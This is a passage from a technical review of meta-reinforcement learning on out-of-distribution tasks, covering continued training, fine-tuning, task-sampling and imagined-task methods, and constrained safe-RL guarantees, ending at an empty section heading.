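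The score divides by the improvement from training from scratch, so training from scratch must have reached the goal at least sometimes. Meta-training therefore did worse on this task than training from scratch, because it removed the aimless wandering that would have led the agent to the goal.

This doesn't quite contradict consistency in the limit. If the agent's actions are random enough, it has a tiny chance of reaching the other side of the circle, and with unlimited episodes it eventually will. But if that chance is one in a billion per episode, the 50,000 episodes in this test would give it only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of receiving even one reward.

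RL² and VariBAD with continued updates did better, at 0.42 and 0.29, apparently by accident. VariBAD also trains a network to predict what happens in the environment, and this network can learn even without rewards. As it learns, its output to the policy changes, and the agent starts to move randomly. As a result, a VariBAD agent trained to go left sometimes ended up on the right. Xiong and colleagues stress that this effect is too random to guarantee that the agent finds the goal.

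### Continued training as a remedy

Continued training on the new task is easy to add to any fixed-weight agent, and unlike methods that alter the training tasks in advance, it does not require guessing what the new task will be. With continued training, VariBAD's score on the circle rose from −0.20 to 0.91. Xiong and colleagues recommend continued training as the baseline for any work on out-of-distribution tasks.

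They also continued meta-training on many tasks from the new range, as a developer might before taking a self-driving car to a new country. Compared with meta-training from scratch on that range, VariBAD scored 0.99 on the ordinary circle and RL² scored 0.84. With sparse rewards, VariBAD scored 0.79 and RL² 0.71, while MAML still failed, at −0.02. On the ordinary circle, none of the three learned the new range faster than a fresh agent.

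Continued training guarantees very little. It lets the agent learn eventually in most of these tests, but no theorem establishes when the agent will be competent. A robot that takes ten actions per second would need more than two days for 2 million steps, whereas meta-reinforcement learning is supposed to need only a few attempts. Nothing keeps the agent safe in the meantime, either. If there is a hole somewhere in the circle, an agent that has to wander until it finds the goal may well fall in before it gets there.

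Someone also has to decide when to switch the updates on. Leaving them on permanently would avoid that decision, but Xiong and colleagues found that doing so can temporarily lower performance on in-distribution tasks, where VariBAD's fixed weights already worked well.

### Updates that lower the return

Adaptation can also make an agent worse at the task it is adapting to. *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Deleu and Bengio, 2018) compared MAML's return at different target velocities before and after one gradient step based on about 20 episodes. On average the step helped, even at velocities outside the training range. But it clearly lowered the return at velocities between 0.6 and 1.1 for the half-cheetah and between 0.6 and 1.6 for the ant, although MAML had trained on such velocities.

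The losses occurred where the initial policy was already at its best. MAML's training objective counts only the return after the update, averaged over tasks, so a loss at one velocity can pay for a gain at another. Deleu and Bengio proposed adding a constraint:

$$\Pr_{M}\Big(\Pr\big(G_{\text{after}}\ge G_{\text{before}}\big)\ge 1-\beta\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

For all but a share $\delta$ of tasks, the probability that the update lowers the return must be at most $\beta$. In early experiments, this constraint did not significantly reduce the problem. Even a method that met it would have a guarantee only for tasks from the training distribution, and could still fail on a share $\delta$ of those.

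An engineer could instead compare the two policies on each new task and keep the better one. The comparison takes extra episodes, and a physical robot would run the worse policy in some of them.

### Plain fine-tuning as a rival

If performance on unfamiliar tasks comes mostly from continued weight updates, meta-training may not be worth doing. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Abbeel and James, 2022) compares meta-training with the simpler method of training one policy on all the training tasks at once, then fine-tuning it on the new task with ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper tests three meta-training methods, RL², PEARL (a context-based method that summarises recent experience in a vector) and Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML).

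The experiments used three sets of tasks. In the video game Coinrun, agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps on each of 20 new ones. In RLBench, a simulated robot arm trained on ten tasks, such as picking up cups, and was then tested on an eleventh. On Atari, agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps on each of five others. Fine-tuning did best on Coinrun and matched Reptile on RLBench. RL², which was tested only on Coinrun, did not improve with practice on new levels, and PEARL did not improve on the new RLBench tasks or Atari games. On Atari, training from scratch was competitive with the other methods, so pretraining on other games brought no reliable benefit.

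The Coinrun levels all come from one generator, so RL² failed there without leaving the training distribution. This seems to conflict with the results in Alver and Precup's *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained RL² on 100,000 levels of a modified Coinrun. On unseen levels, the agent searched for the coin in the first episode and went straight to it in the second. The modification probably explains the difference. The original game requires no exploration, which leaves the agent little to remember, so Alver and Precup hid the coin at either the far left or the far right.

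Zhao and colleagues assumed that a single observation reveals which task the agent is in, which they suggest is why PEARL never learned to use its context. Their comparison is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning works better on visibly different tasks when the agent has plenty of time to practise, but weaker evidence about tasks like the circle, where the agent has only a few episodes to discover something hidden.

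Alver and Precup also tested a shift in difficulty. Training only on easy levels was enough for levels of mixed difficulty in Heist, a game of keys and locked doors, but not in the modified Coinrun. The agent can explore Heist at random without dying, but in Coinrun careless exploration in the first episode often kills it before it learns anything useful for the second.

### In-context agents on shifted tasks

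Recent in-context agents are larger and train on more varied data than the networks of 2021, but their weights still don't change on a new task. Moeini and colleagues point out that results are hard to compare across benchmarks because each one tests a different kind of generalisation. The new task may have a hidden goal in a new place, different friction, or entirely new game rules.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, tested a shift much like that of Xiong and colleagues. They trained the half-cheetah on the lower part of a range of target velocities and tested it on the higher part, and did the same with running directions for the ant. Their method, S-ICQL, learns to estimate the value of actions as well as to imitate stored data. It had the best return on both shifted tests, but did much worse than on the unshifted ones. On velocity, its return fell 48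 points, from −35 to −83, where higher is better. Six other in-context methods lost between 39 and 59 points, so S-ICQL led because its unshifted return was higher, not because it lost less. On direction, the seven methods lost between 18% and 65% of their return.

An eighth method, UNICORN, lost far more than any other on velocity, falling from −55 to −258, but lost the least on direction, at 12%. A method's performance under one kind of shift therefore does little to predict its performance under another. The velocity losses may also partly reflect the difficulty of high speeds for any agent, rather than the shift itself. Xiong and colleagues separated these effects by comparing each agent with one trained on the test task. Liu and colleagues did not make this comparison for the shifted tests.

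In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on six types of task in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles, and tested on four other types. Their method, CV-ICRL, extends the algorithm distillation of Laskin and colleagues by also predicting how well the agent will do and adding this prediction to the context. They compared it with plain algorithm distillation and with DPT, a transformer trained to predict the best action from a sample of experience. The table shows the success rate, followed by the average return per episode.

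| Unseen task type | Algorithm distillation | CV-ICRL | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal (small) | 90%, 0.45 | 100%, 0.76 | 0%, 0.00 |
| The same in a larger room | 100%, 0.44 | 100%, 0.63 | 0%, 0.00 |
| Cross lava in a larger room | 100%, 0.64 | 100%, 0.81 | 0%, 0.00 |
| Find a goal somewhere in four rooms | 75%, 0.11 | 65%, 0.19 | 25%, 0.23 |

Two kinds of fixed-weight agent succeeded on types of task that they had never seen, which seems to contradict the results of 2021, but three of the four types recombine familiar parts. Training included unlocking doors with keys, reaching goals past walls in large rooms, and crossing lava in smaller ones. The four-room puzzle, in which the goal can be anywhere, comes closest to requiring a new search strategy, and returns there were very low. The success rates also overstate how well the agents did. Algorithm distillation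 has a 75% success rate in the four rooms with an average return of only 0.11, so the rate presumably counts a puzzle as solved if the agent solves it at least once. DPT had the highest average return of the three on this puzzle. Its zeros elsewhere are weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because in a separate test it also failed almost completely on two of the task types from training.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often an episode's return was at least 5% below that of the episode before. On new layouts of one familiar wall-crossing puzzle, this happened in 16% of episodes for algorithm distillation and 13% for CV-ICRL. Some of these drops are due to chance, but in another gridworld algorithm distillation often kept doing worse for several episodes after a bad one. A variant that learns from artificial histories, made by adding gradually less noise to a finished policy, had such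 drops in more than 70% of episodes on four of six task types. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also found that this variant failed to generalise to out-of-distribution tasks in a gridworld with safety costs.

### New rewards and new behaviour

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test similar to the circle example. An agent has to reach a hidden goal in a wind of unknown direction, and training leaves out all goals in the upper-left quadrant. A conventionally meta-trained agent did poorly on goals in that quadrant. Their agent, MetaBFM, did much better than the conventional agent there and almost as well in the other three quadrants.

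MetaBFM also learns without rewards. It learns features $\phi(s)$ of each state $s$ and a policy for every objective of the form $\phi(s)^\top z$, where $z$ is a vector of weights. On a new task it collects states $s_i$ and rewards $r_i$, and finds the objective that fits them best:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\sum_i\big(r_i-\phi(s_i)^\top z\big)^2$$

The agent then follows the policy for $z^*$. Unlike the belief of a Bayesian agent trained on three quadrants, this calculation does not rule out goals in the fourth quadrant. However, it requires that the learned features can express the new reward and that the agent has learned how to obtain it. On one task, MetaBFM was still improving after 20 episodes, although it had trained with only three episodes at a time.

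Harder tests showed the limits. A simulated walker had trained with 10,000 different bodies but was rewarded only for walking. When it was given new rewards for crouching or walking backwards, conventional meta-training failed and MetaBFM kept improving. On Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM failed on all five held-out tasks, but it could learn to reach new target positions that it had visited while exploring. Grigsby and colleagues thus extended generalisation to new rewards for behaviour the agent could already produce, but not to new manipulation skills. The METTA agent of Najar and colleagues did better on held-out Meta-World task families, but it does not keep all its weights fixed, and the two studies held out different tasks.

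A small experiment in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that fixed weights can encode a general learning rule, so fixed-weight agents aren't necessarily limited to recognising familiar tasks. The transformer was trained on random nine-state tasks to carry out SARSA, a standard rule for updating estimates of how good each action is. With its weights frozen, it then improved a policy over 100 updates of 20 steps each on a three-by-three grid with a cliff, a kind of task it had never encountered. The experiment tested only one tiny task, with the same number of states as in training, and the transformer output parameters for a simple policy rather than actions.

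### Tasks that change during deployment

All the experiments so far keep the new task fixed while the agent adapts. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the conventional assumption in meta-reinforcement learning and contrasts it with tasks whose dynamics or rewards change over time.

An agent can fail when the goal changes during a task, even if the goal stays within the training range. Suppose the goal on the circle jumps from 20 degrees to −20 degrees, both within the right-hand quarter. A Bayesian agent that assumes a fixed goal gives old and new readings equal weight. If it took 200 noisy readings from one spot before the jump, it needs about 200 more from there before it considers the two goals equally likely. Meta-training only on fixed tasks never rewards an agent for discarding old evidence.

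Run and Ding call this a problem of context validity. They measure the value of one item $c$ in the context $C$ by how much it improves the agent's expected return:

$$\nu(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a\mid C)-Q(s,a\mid C\setminus\{c\})\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the expected return, under the current task, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ with the given context. The value of a past episode can turn negative when the task changes, and positive again if the old task returns. Run and Ding therefore argue that good results on held-out tasks do not show that an agent can cope with change. They want researchers to report how quickly agents recover after a change, how much outdated context harms them, and dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for the task at each moment. An average return can hide a disastrous period after each change if performance in between is good. Run and Ding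 also note that theoretical guarantees for in-context learning usually assume a coherent context from a stable family of tasks.

Shortening the memory is the obvious way to make old evidence drop out sooner, but it can hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues gave CV-ICRL a context of 400 steps. When they trained a version with 200 steps instead, the average return on new layouts of one wall-crossing puzzle fell from 0.945 to 0.037, even though the task did not change while the agent was working on it.

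## Experiments that widen or harden the training tasks

Updating an agent's weights on a new task helps only once the agent is facing that task, when mistakes may be harmful. Researchers have therefore also tried to prepare the agent beforehand by changing the meta-training tasks. Some methods train it more on tasks where it does badly, and others generate new tasks. Both often improve results on shifted tasks. But someone has to choose the set of tasks that the method can search or generate, and the improvement may not extend to changes outside that set.

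### Three training objectives

Let $J_M(\theta)$ be the expected return of an agent with parameters $\theta$ on task $M$. Ordinary meta-training maximises the average of $J_M$ over the training distribution $p$. A designer can instead maximise the lowest return over a chosen set of tasks $\mathcal{M}$, or the lowest average return over a "ball", meaning all task distributions $q$ within some distance $\epsilon$ of $p$:

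$$\underbrace{\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}\left[J_M(\theta)\right]}_{\text{average}}\qquad\underbrace{\max_\theta\,\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}}J_M(\theta)}_{\text{worst task}}\qquad\underbrace{\max_\theta\,\min_{q:\,D(p,q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{M\sim q}\left[J_M(\theta)\right]}_{\text{ball of distributions}}$$

Suppose that 70% of training roads are dry, 20% wet and 10% icy, and that a driving agent can learn one of three policies with the made-up returns below. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the least favourable distribution for each policy takes 20 percentage points from its best road type and adds them to its worst.

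| Policy | Dry | Wet | Icy | Average | Worst task | Ball of radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 80 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 66 |
| Moderate | 85 | 80 | 50 | 80.5 | 50 | 73.5 |
| Cautious | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The fast policy is best on the average, the cautious one on the worst task, and the moderate one under the ball. If the ball's radius is below about 0.085, the fast policy is best under the ball too, and if it is above about 0.59, the cautious one is. None of these calculations includes a flooded road, so any of the three policies could fail on one.

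If no policy can do well on some task, the worst-task objective also gives no reason to prefer one policy over another, because the lowest return is about the same for all of them. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medical treatments in which a fatal outcome is sometimes unavoidable. Measuring regret against the best policy for each task avoids this problem, because a hopeless task then adds no regret.

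### Searching for the hardest task

Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the largest regret over a set of tasks. Their method, AdMRL, assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics and that their rewards follow a known formula with adjustable numbers $\psi$, such as a target velocity. Meta-training produces a model of the dynamics. Given a new $\psi$, the agent trains a policy inside this model, so it does not have to discover the reward by exploring. Training repeats three steps:

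1. The agent trains a policy for the current task inside the learned model.
2. It practises the task in the real environment, which improves both the model and the policy, until the policy is nearly optimal.
3. The algorithm uses the policies from the first two steps to estimate how the regret changes with $\psi$. It then moves $\psi$ towards higher regret, without leaving the chosen set.

To test generalisation, Lin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant to match two-dimensional target velocities in the square $[-3,3]^2$, then tested it on targets outside that square, up to the edges of $[-5,5]^2$. After 6,000 samples of practice on each new target, AdMRL had much lower regret than two versions of the method that drew their training tasks at random. Its model also predicted the ant's motion more accurately there, probably because the search for hard tasks quickly reached the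 edge of the training square and so gave the model more data on fast running.

AdMRL also used fewer training tasks (10 or 20, against 150 for both MAML and PEARL) and fewer samples (at most 0.8 million, against 80 million for MAML and 2.5 million for PEARL). It still had higher average returns, but the comparison favours it because MAML and PEARL have to infer the reward.

If the search always found the hardest task, the regret on that task would be an upper limit for every task in the set, which is stronger than a limit on the average. But a search by small steps can stop at a task that is harder than its neighbours but not the hardest in the set, and Lin and colleagues checked the worst case on a grid of 36 targets. For tasks outside the set, the only evidence is experimental, and it covers new rewards under unchanged dynamics. If the dynamics changed, for example on a slippery floor,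 the learned model would be wrong. Lin and colleagues write that robustness to shifts is "challenging, if not impossible" when the family of test tasks is unknown.

### Training for the worst-off tasks

Greenberg and colleagues compromise between optimising for the average task and for the worst one. They maximise the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks, a quantity called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero only the worst task counts. In the driving example, the worst 20% of tasks for the fast and moderate policies are all the icy roads and half of the wet ones. The CVaR is then 40 for the fast policy, 65 for the moderate policy and 60 for the cautious policy.

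Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, RoML, trains for this by learning from every task and, after each batch, shifting the sampling distribution towards tasks with low returns. The more obvious method, which runs the agent on a batch of tasks and learns only from the worst ones, wastes most of the data and failed to learn at all on the half-cheetah.

In a navigation test, the agent could cross a bridge that rain made slippery or take a longer way round. VariBAD learned to cross the bridge and occasionally fell off. With RoML and $\alpha=1\%$, the same agent learned to go round. Greenberg and colleagues also ran 18 experiments with simulated robots and $\alpha=5\%$. RoML raised the return on the worst 5% of tasks in all 18, and the average over all tasks in five. For a half-cheetah of varying mass, the worst-5% return rose from 1,072 to 1,259, but for an ant with a varying body it rose only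 from 1,365 to 1,368, a difference within the noise.

CVaR is also the lowest average return that can result from any distribution shift that makes no task more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. With $\alpha=5\%$, some tasks can become 20 times as common without the average return falling below the CVaR. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) similarly treats the worst fraction as a shifted version of the original task distribution. However, a task outside the support has probability zero in training, so no $\alpha$ above zero covers it. RoML also requires a known task distribution and a chosen family of sampling distributions. If every distribution in that family has a single peak, RoML cannot concentrate on two separate groups of hard tasks.

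Later work has reduced the computation needed to find hard tasks. Model predictive task sampling trains a second network to predict how badly the agent will do on a task, so it can screen many candidates without running the agent on them. In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that with a large pool of candidates, the tasks with the highest predicted difficulty tend to cluster. They added a reward for variety, which let them screen 64 candidates for every task they trained on.

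The predictions are also out of date, because the network learns how hard each task was for the previous version of the agent, and one update can reverse the ranking. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to estimate difficulty one update ahead. They prove that, for smooth losses and a predictor that captures how the losses are drifting, the error due to this lag shrinks from the order of the learning rate to the order of its square. They also report better returns on the hardest tasks in meta-reinforcement learning. But the theorem limits the error in predicted difficulty, not the agent's failures, and the candidate tasks still come from the original task distribution.

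### Practising on imagined tasks

Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, generate new tasks by mixing old ones. Their method, LDM, uses the same kind of encoder as VariBAD, which summarises each task as a short vector $m$. If one training task rewards walking east and another rewards walking north, a vector halfway between theirs may describe a task that rewards walking north-east. LDM mixes the vectors of $n$ training tasks with random weights:

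$$\hat m=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i m_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\beta w_i-\frac{\beta-1}{n}$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are random positive numbers that add up to 1, with every such combination equally likely. With $\beta=1$, the imagined task lies between the training tasks. A larger $\beta$ allows negative weights, so the imagined task can lie outside the range of the training tasks. For example, if two training tasks have target velocities 1 and 2, and the vector tracks velocity exactly, then $\beta=1$ gives imagined targets between 1 and 2, and $\beta=2$ gives targets between 0.5 and 2.5. The decoder turns $\hat m$ into rewards, and the agent trains on the imagined tasks alongside the real ones.

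Lee and Chung trained LDM on a gridworld with 18 possible goals and tested it on 27 others. On average it reached 19 of the 27. In the example they show, the agent searched the training goals first and then the remaining cells. A Bayesian agent would do the same if it gave those remaining cells a small prior probability.

A decoder trained in the usual way predicts no reward in cells that never contained a training goal, whatever the value of the vector $m$. Lee and Chung therefore applied dropout, which randomly blanks out part of a network's input, to 70% of the decoder's information about position. This forced the decoder to rely on $m$, and it began to predict rewards in new cells. In a second gridworld, a larger $\beta$ improved returns on goals outside the training area but lowered returns on goals inside it.

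*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) identified two weaknesses in LDM. Its vectors often do not reflect how tasks differ, and it generates new rewards but not new dynamics. The paper's method, TAVT, requires the distance between two tasks' vectors to match the average difference in their rewards and next states. The decoder generates next states as well as rewards, and the encoder must recover the original vector from the generated experience. Another network learns to distinguish generated experience from real experience, and the decoder learns to generate experience that this network classifies as real.

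They tested TAVT on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target position or push an object to one. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs. "Inner" means the agent trained on targets in the outer part of the target area and was tested on targets in the inner part, and "outer" means the reverse.

| Test | RL² | VariBAD | LDM | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, same area as training | 95% | 73% | 76% | 98% |
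| Reach, inner | 86% | 82% | 87% | 96% |
| Reach, outer | 73% | 82% | 79% | 99% |
| Push, same area as training | 98% | 88% | 83% | 98% |
| Push, inner | 79% | 83% | 77% | 98% |
| Push, outer | 38% | 65% | 72% | 92% |

The comparison between TAVT and RL² on pushing is the most informative, because both succeeded 98% of the time on the training area. On outer targets, TAVT's success rate fell only to 92%, while RL²'s fell to 38%. LDM's imagined tasks brought little benefit here, since it averaged 79% over the four shifted tests, against 78% for VariBAD.

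Imagined dynamics proved harder to use than imagined rewards because errors in the generated next states made the agent overestimate its returns. Kim and colleagues had the best results on robots of varying mass when they blended 10% of each generated next state with 90% of the real one, so the agent practised with only a tenth of the imagined change in dynamics.

Imagined rollouts can also help when an agent can train only on stored data. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method called MetaSTAR reached high returns within its first episode on out-of-distribution tasks. CORRO, a competing method, did well on in-distribution tasks but much worse on out-of-distribution ones.

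No theorem covers the tasks that LDM or TAVT generates. Most of Kim and colleagues' test tasks also lie between training tasks. For instance, their half-cheetah trained at target velocities below 0.5 and between 3 and 3.5, and was tested at target velocities from 0.75 to 2.75. Mixing makes sense when tasks vary along a scale such as velocity or position, but it is unclear what task lies halfway between opening a drawer and pressing a button.

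### Extending data to nearby contexts

If the designer knows how the dynamics and rewards depend on a task's parameters, calculus can replace the learned generator. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, call these parameters the context $c$, for example a robot's mass or a target velocity. The agent trains in a single context $c_0$. For each step it takes, the method calculates approximately what would have happened in a nearby context $c_0+\Delta c$. If $T$ gives the next state $s'$ and $R$ the reward $r$, the artificial step has

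$$\bar s'=s'+\frac{\partial T}{\partial c}\Delta c,\qquad\bar r=r+\frac{\partial R}{\partial c}\Delta c+\frac{\partial R}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial T}{\partial c}\Delta c$$

In one of their test problems, the next state is $s'=s+a+c$ and the reward is $s'\cdot c$. The formula gets the new state exactly right but misses the new reward by $\|\Delta c\|^2$, so a change of 0.1 in the context causes an error of 0.01 per step, and a change of 0.5 causes an error of 0.25.

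The general theorem has the same form. A Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces the true dynamics and rewards with the approximate ones. For a fixed policy, the resulting values differ from the true ones by at most a constant times $\|c-c_0\|^2$. Chapman and colleagues, who introduced the equation, also prove that if the two sets of values are close for all sufficiently smooth policies, a near-optimal smooth policy for the approximate problem is near-optimal for the real one. This is a rare guarantee for tasks outside the support.

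The assumptions are strong, though. The agent must observe the context rather than infer it, and the designer must supply the derivatives. Rewards and dynamics must change smoothly with the context, which collisions can violate. The theorem also restricts how far ahead the agent can look. If the next state and the policy's action both change as fast as the current state, the discount factor must be below one half. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. The squared error still appeared in a small gridworld with a discount factor of 0.9.

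In most of Chapman and colleagues' experiments, the artificial data worked about as well as real data from nearby contexts. On a pendulum, both kinds of data clearly beat training on $c_0$ alone. On a half-cheetah, both gave nearly the same return at target velocities from 0 to 2 as at the training velocity, but above 2.6, training on $c_0$ alone did best.

### Preparing for several sizes of shift

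The size of a future shift is usually unknown. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DiAMetR, which trains several agents, each for shifts within a different radius, and chooses among them at test time. DiAMetR learns a generator that turns a vector into rewards or dynamics. For each radius, training alternates between improving the agent on the current distribution of vectors and shifting that distribution towards tasks where the agent does badly. A penalty keeps the shift within the radius.

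They analyse a simple model that fits the circle example. Suppose the circle has 100 possible goals, 25 of them in the right-hand quarter used for training. The agent checks one random goal per episode, with probabilities fixed by training, until it finds the right one. If the right goal is $g$ and the agent checks it with probability $d(g)$, the search takes $1/d(g)$ episodes on average. The table shows the best probabilities for different assumed shares of goals outside the training quarter.

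| Share of outside goals assumed in training | Episodes to find a training goal | Episodes to find an outside goal | Average if the true share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | never finds it | infinite |
| 1% | 29 | 506 | 77 |
| 10% | 39 | 205 | 56 |
| 50% | 68 | 118 | 73 |

Assuming too small a shift is about as bad here as assuming too large a shift, but assuming none is far worse. Training agents for a series of closely spaced radii ensures that at least one radius is nearly right.

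At test time, DiAMetR treats each agent as an arm of a bandit and uses Thompson sampling to find the best one over 250 trials. Ajay and colleagues tested it on four simulated robot problems, such as an ant walking to a hidden target and a robot arm pushing a block. It matched or outperformed RL², VariBAD and a third method, even though those agents could also fine-tune for 250 trials. Its returns fell as the shift grew, but more slowly than theirs.

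Over enough trials, Thompson sampling settles on the best of the available agents, but all of them may be poor. The shift also has to stay the same throughout, and during the 250 trials the robot will sometimes run an unsuitable agent. A ball of radius 0.1 nats in the divergence that DiAMetR uses includes every distribution in which up to 9.5% of tasks are completely new, but in practice the algorithm can search only among tasks that its generator can produce.

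### Whether a broad enough set makes every task familiar

One reply to all these limits is to make the training set broad enough to contain every realistic task. Theorems for in-distribution tasks would then apply. AdA's results improved with larger pools of tasks, which suggests that breadth helps.

But a set of training tasks can be broad in one respect and still too narrow in another. MetaBFM, the agent of Grigsby and colleagues, trained on a wide range of objectives. It achieved near-perfect results on six sets of robot-arm tasks that each vary a single skill, and it matched conventional meta-training on the 45 manipulation tasks used in training, but it failed on all five held-out manipulation tasks. Liu's bound for a subset of tasks suggests that adding more tasks may not help either if they are unrelated to the new one.

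Training on a wider range of tasks also has drawbacks. Biedenkapp (2026) warns in *Contextual Intelligence* that training on very varied environments often produces behaviour that works on average but is suboptimal in each one, and that worst-case training makes agents overly conservative. The problem is most serious for agents that cannot tell which environment they are in. If a hidden switch determines which of two buttons gives a reward, an agent without memory can only guess, while an agent with memory can find out in one attempt. But even an agent that adapts has to search for longer when more tasks are possible. In the model with 100 goals, training evenly on the whole circle raises the average search for a right-hand goal from 25 episodes to 100.

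The earlier limit on the failure rate in deployment, $Cf+q$, helps to estimate whether widening the training tasks is worthwhile. The limit was 3.84% when the failure rate in training was $f=0.46\%$, $C$ was 4, and training covered a share $q=2\%$ of real tasks too thinly or not at all. Suppose a designer widens the simulator until $q$ is only 0.1%, but each realistic task comes up a tenth as often, so that $C$ is 40. If $f$ stays the same, the limit rises to 18.5%. To benefit from the wider set, the designer has to show that the agent is more reliable across all of it. Passing 10,000 fresh tasks without a failure, instead of 1,000, would lower $f$ to 0.046% and the limit to 1.94%.

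The reply is therefore a claim about $q$, which is easier to check for a warehouse than for homes. Even a good sample of today's homes cannot include a kind of appliance that goes on sale next year.

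## Theorems about safety while the agent adapts

Training on a wider range of tasks can raise an agent's return on a new task, but return measures only reward. If the designer sets no penalty for falling into a hole in the floor, an agent that falls in and climbs out on its way to the goal may receive almost as much reward as one that walks round it. Safety theorems therefore limit a separate cost. The strongest of them cover every policy the agent runs while it adapts, but only if training has already produced a single policy that is safe on all the tasks the agent could meet.

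### High return with high cost

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing itself upwards. An agent that started from another task's policy reached high rewards but did not satisfy both of its cost limits. Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, found the same pattern in simulated navigation, where a standard algorithm without constraints converged to high returns but far exceeded the cost limit.

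Adding a penalty to the reward does not solve this as long as training maximises an average over tasks. Suppose a shortcut raises the return by 5 on 99 of 100 equally likely tasks, but leads into a hole with a penalty of 100 on the other. Taking the shortcut gains 3.95 on average, so meta-training favours it, and the agent falls into the hole every time it faces that one task. A penalty above 495 would make avoiding the shortcut better on average, but this threshold depends on how common the bad task is.

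Adaptation adds a risk because the agent has to act before it knows which task it faces. Suppose the hole is in one of ten equally likely places, and the agent gets no warning until it falls in. If its first route crosses three of those places, it has a 30% chance of falling, however good its memory is. Memory helps it avoid a second fall, but its behaviour before the first useful observation has to come entirely from training.

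### The constrained problem

In a constrained MDP, task $M$ has a cost $c_M$ as well as a reward, and the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi V_r^M(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_M(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

where $V_r^M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $d$ is the cost limit. The difference $d-V_c^M(\pi)$ is the policy's safety margin on that task. A policy is feasible if its margin is not negative.

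Most theory in this area assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a margin of at least $\xi>0$. With finitely many actions, this guarantees that a best feasible policy exists among those that depend only on the current state. In meta-reinforcement learning, the weaker version of the condition requires each task to have its own policy with a positive margin. The stronger version, called the simultaneous Slater's condition, requires one policy to have a margin of at least $\xi$ on every task in the family.

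Both versions exclude an absolute ban, because if costs cannot be negative and the limit is zero, no policy can keep its expected cost below the limit by a positive margin. A designer who wants no collisions at all has to allow a small expected number of them before a theorem of this kind applies.

### Violations averaged over tasks

Khattar and colleagues describe their results as the first provable guarantees for safe meta-reinforcement learning. Their agent meets $T$ tasks one after another and takes $M$ learning steps on each. Within a task it runs CRPO, an algorithm that improves the return while the costs are within their limits and otherwise reduces one of the costs that is too high. After each task, a meta-learner adjusts the starting policy and the learning rate for the next. The theorem bounds the average violation

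$$\bar R=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V_c^{M_t}(\hat\pi_t)\right]-d_t\right)$$

where $\hat\pi_t$ is the policy that CRPO returns at the end of task $t$.

If the average violation over 100 tasks is 0.01, one task can exceed its limit by 1 while the other 99 are exactly at their limits. The excess can be much larger, because tasks below their limits count as negative. If 99 tasks finish 0.5 below their limits, the hundredth can exceed its own by 50.5 and the average is still 0.01. The theorem also doesn't cover the policies that the agent ran before CRPO returned $\hat\pi_t$.

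The bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat D^2+\mathcal{E}_T/T+T^{-1/2}}{M}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_T$ adds up the errors in the meta-learner's estimates, and $\hat D^2$ measures how far the policies for the separate tasks are from the best common starting policy. Adding tasks shrinks the term $T^{-1/2}$ but not $\hat D^2$. Once $\hat D^2$ dominates, reducing the bound to a tenth of its value takes 100 times as many learning steps on each task.

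CRPO's guarantee requires the starting policy to give every action at least some fixed positive probability in every state, which is awkward for safety. If that minimum is 1% and the agent walks along a cliff edge for 50 steps, it has at least a 39% chance of stepping over. Khattar and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks such as Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses ice with holes in it. The method reached higher rewards and lower violations sooner than other ways of choosing a starting policy. They leave achieving zero violation to future work.

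### Constraining the adapted policy

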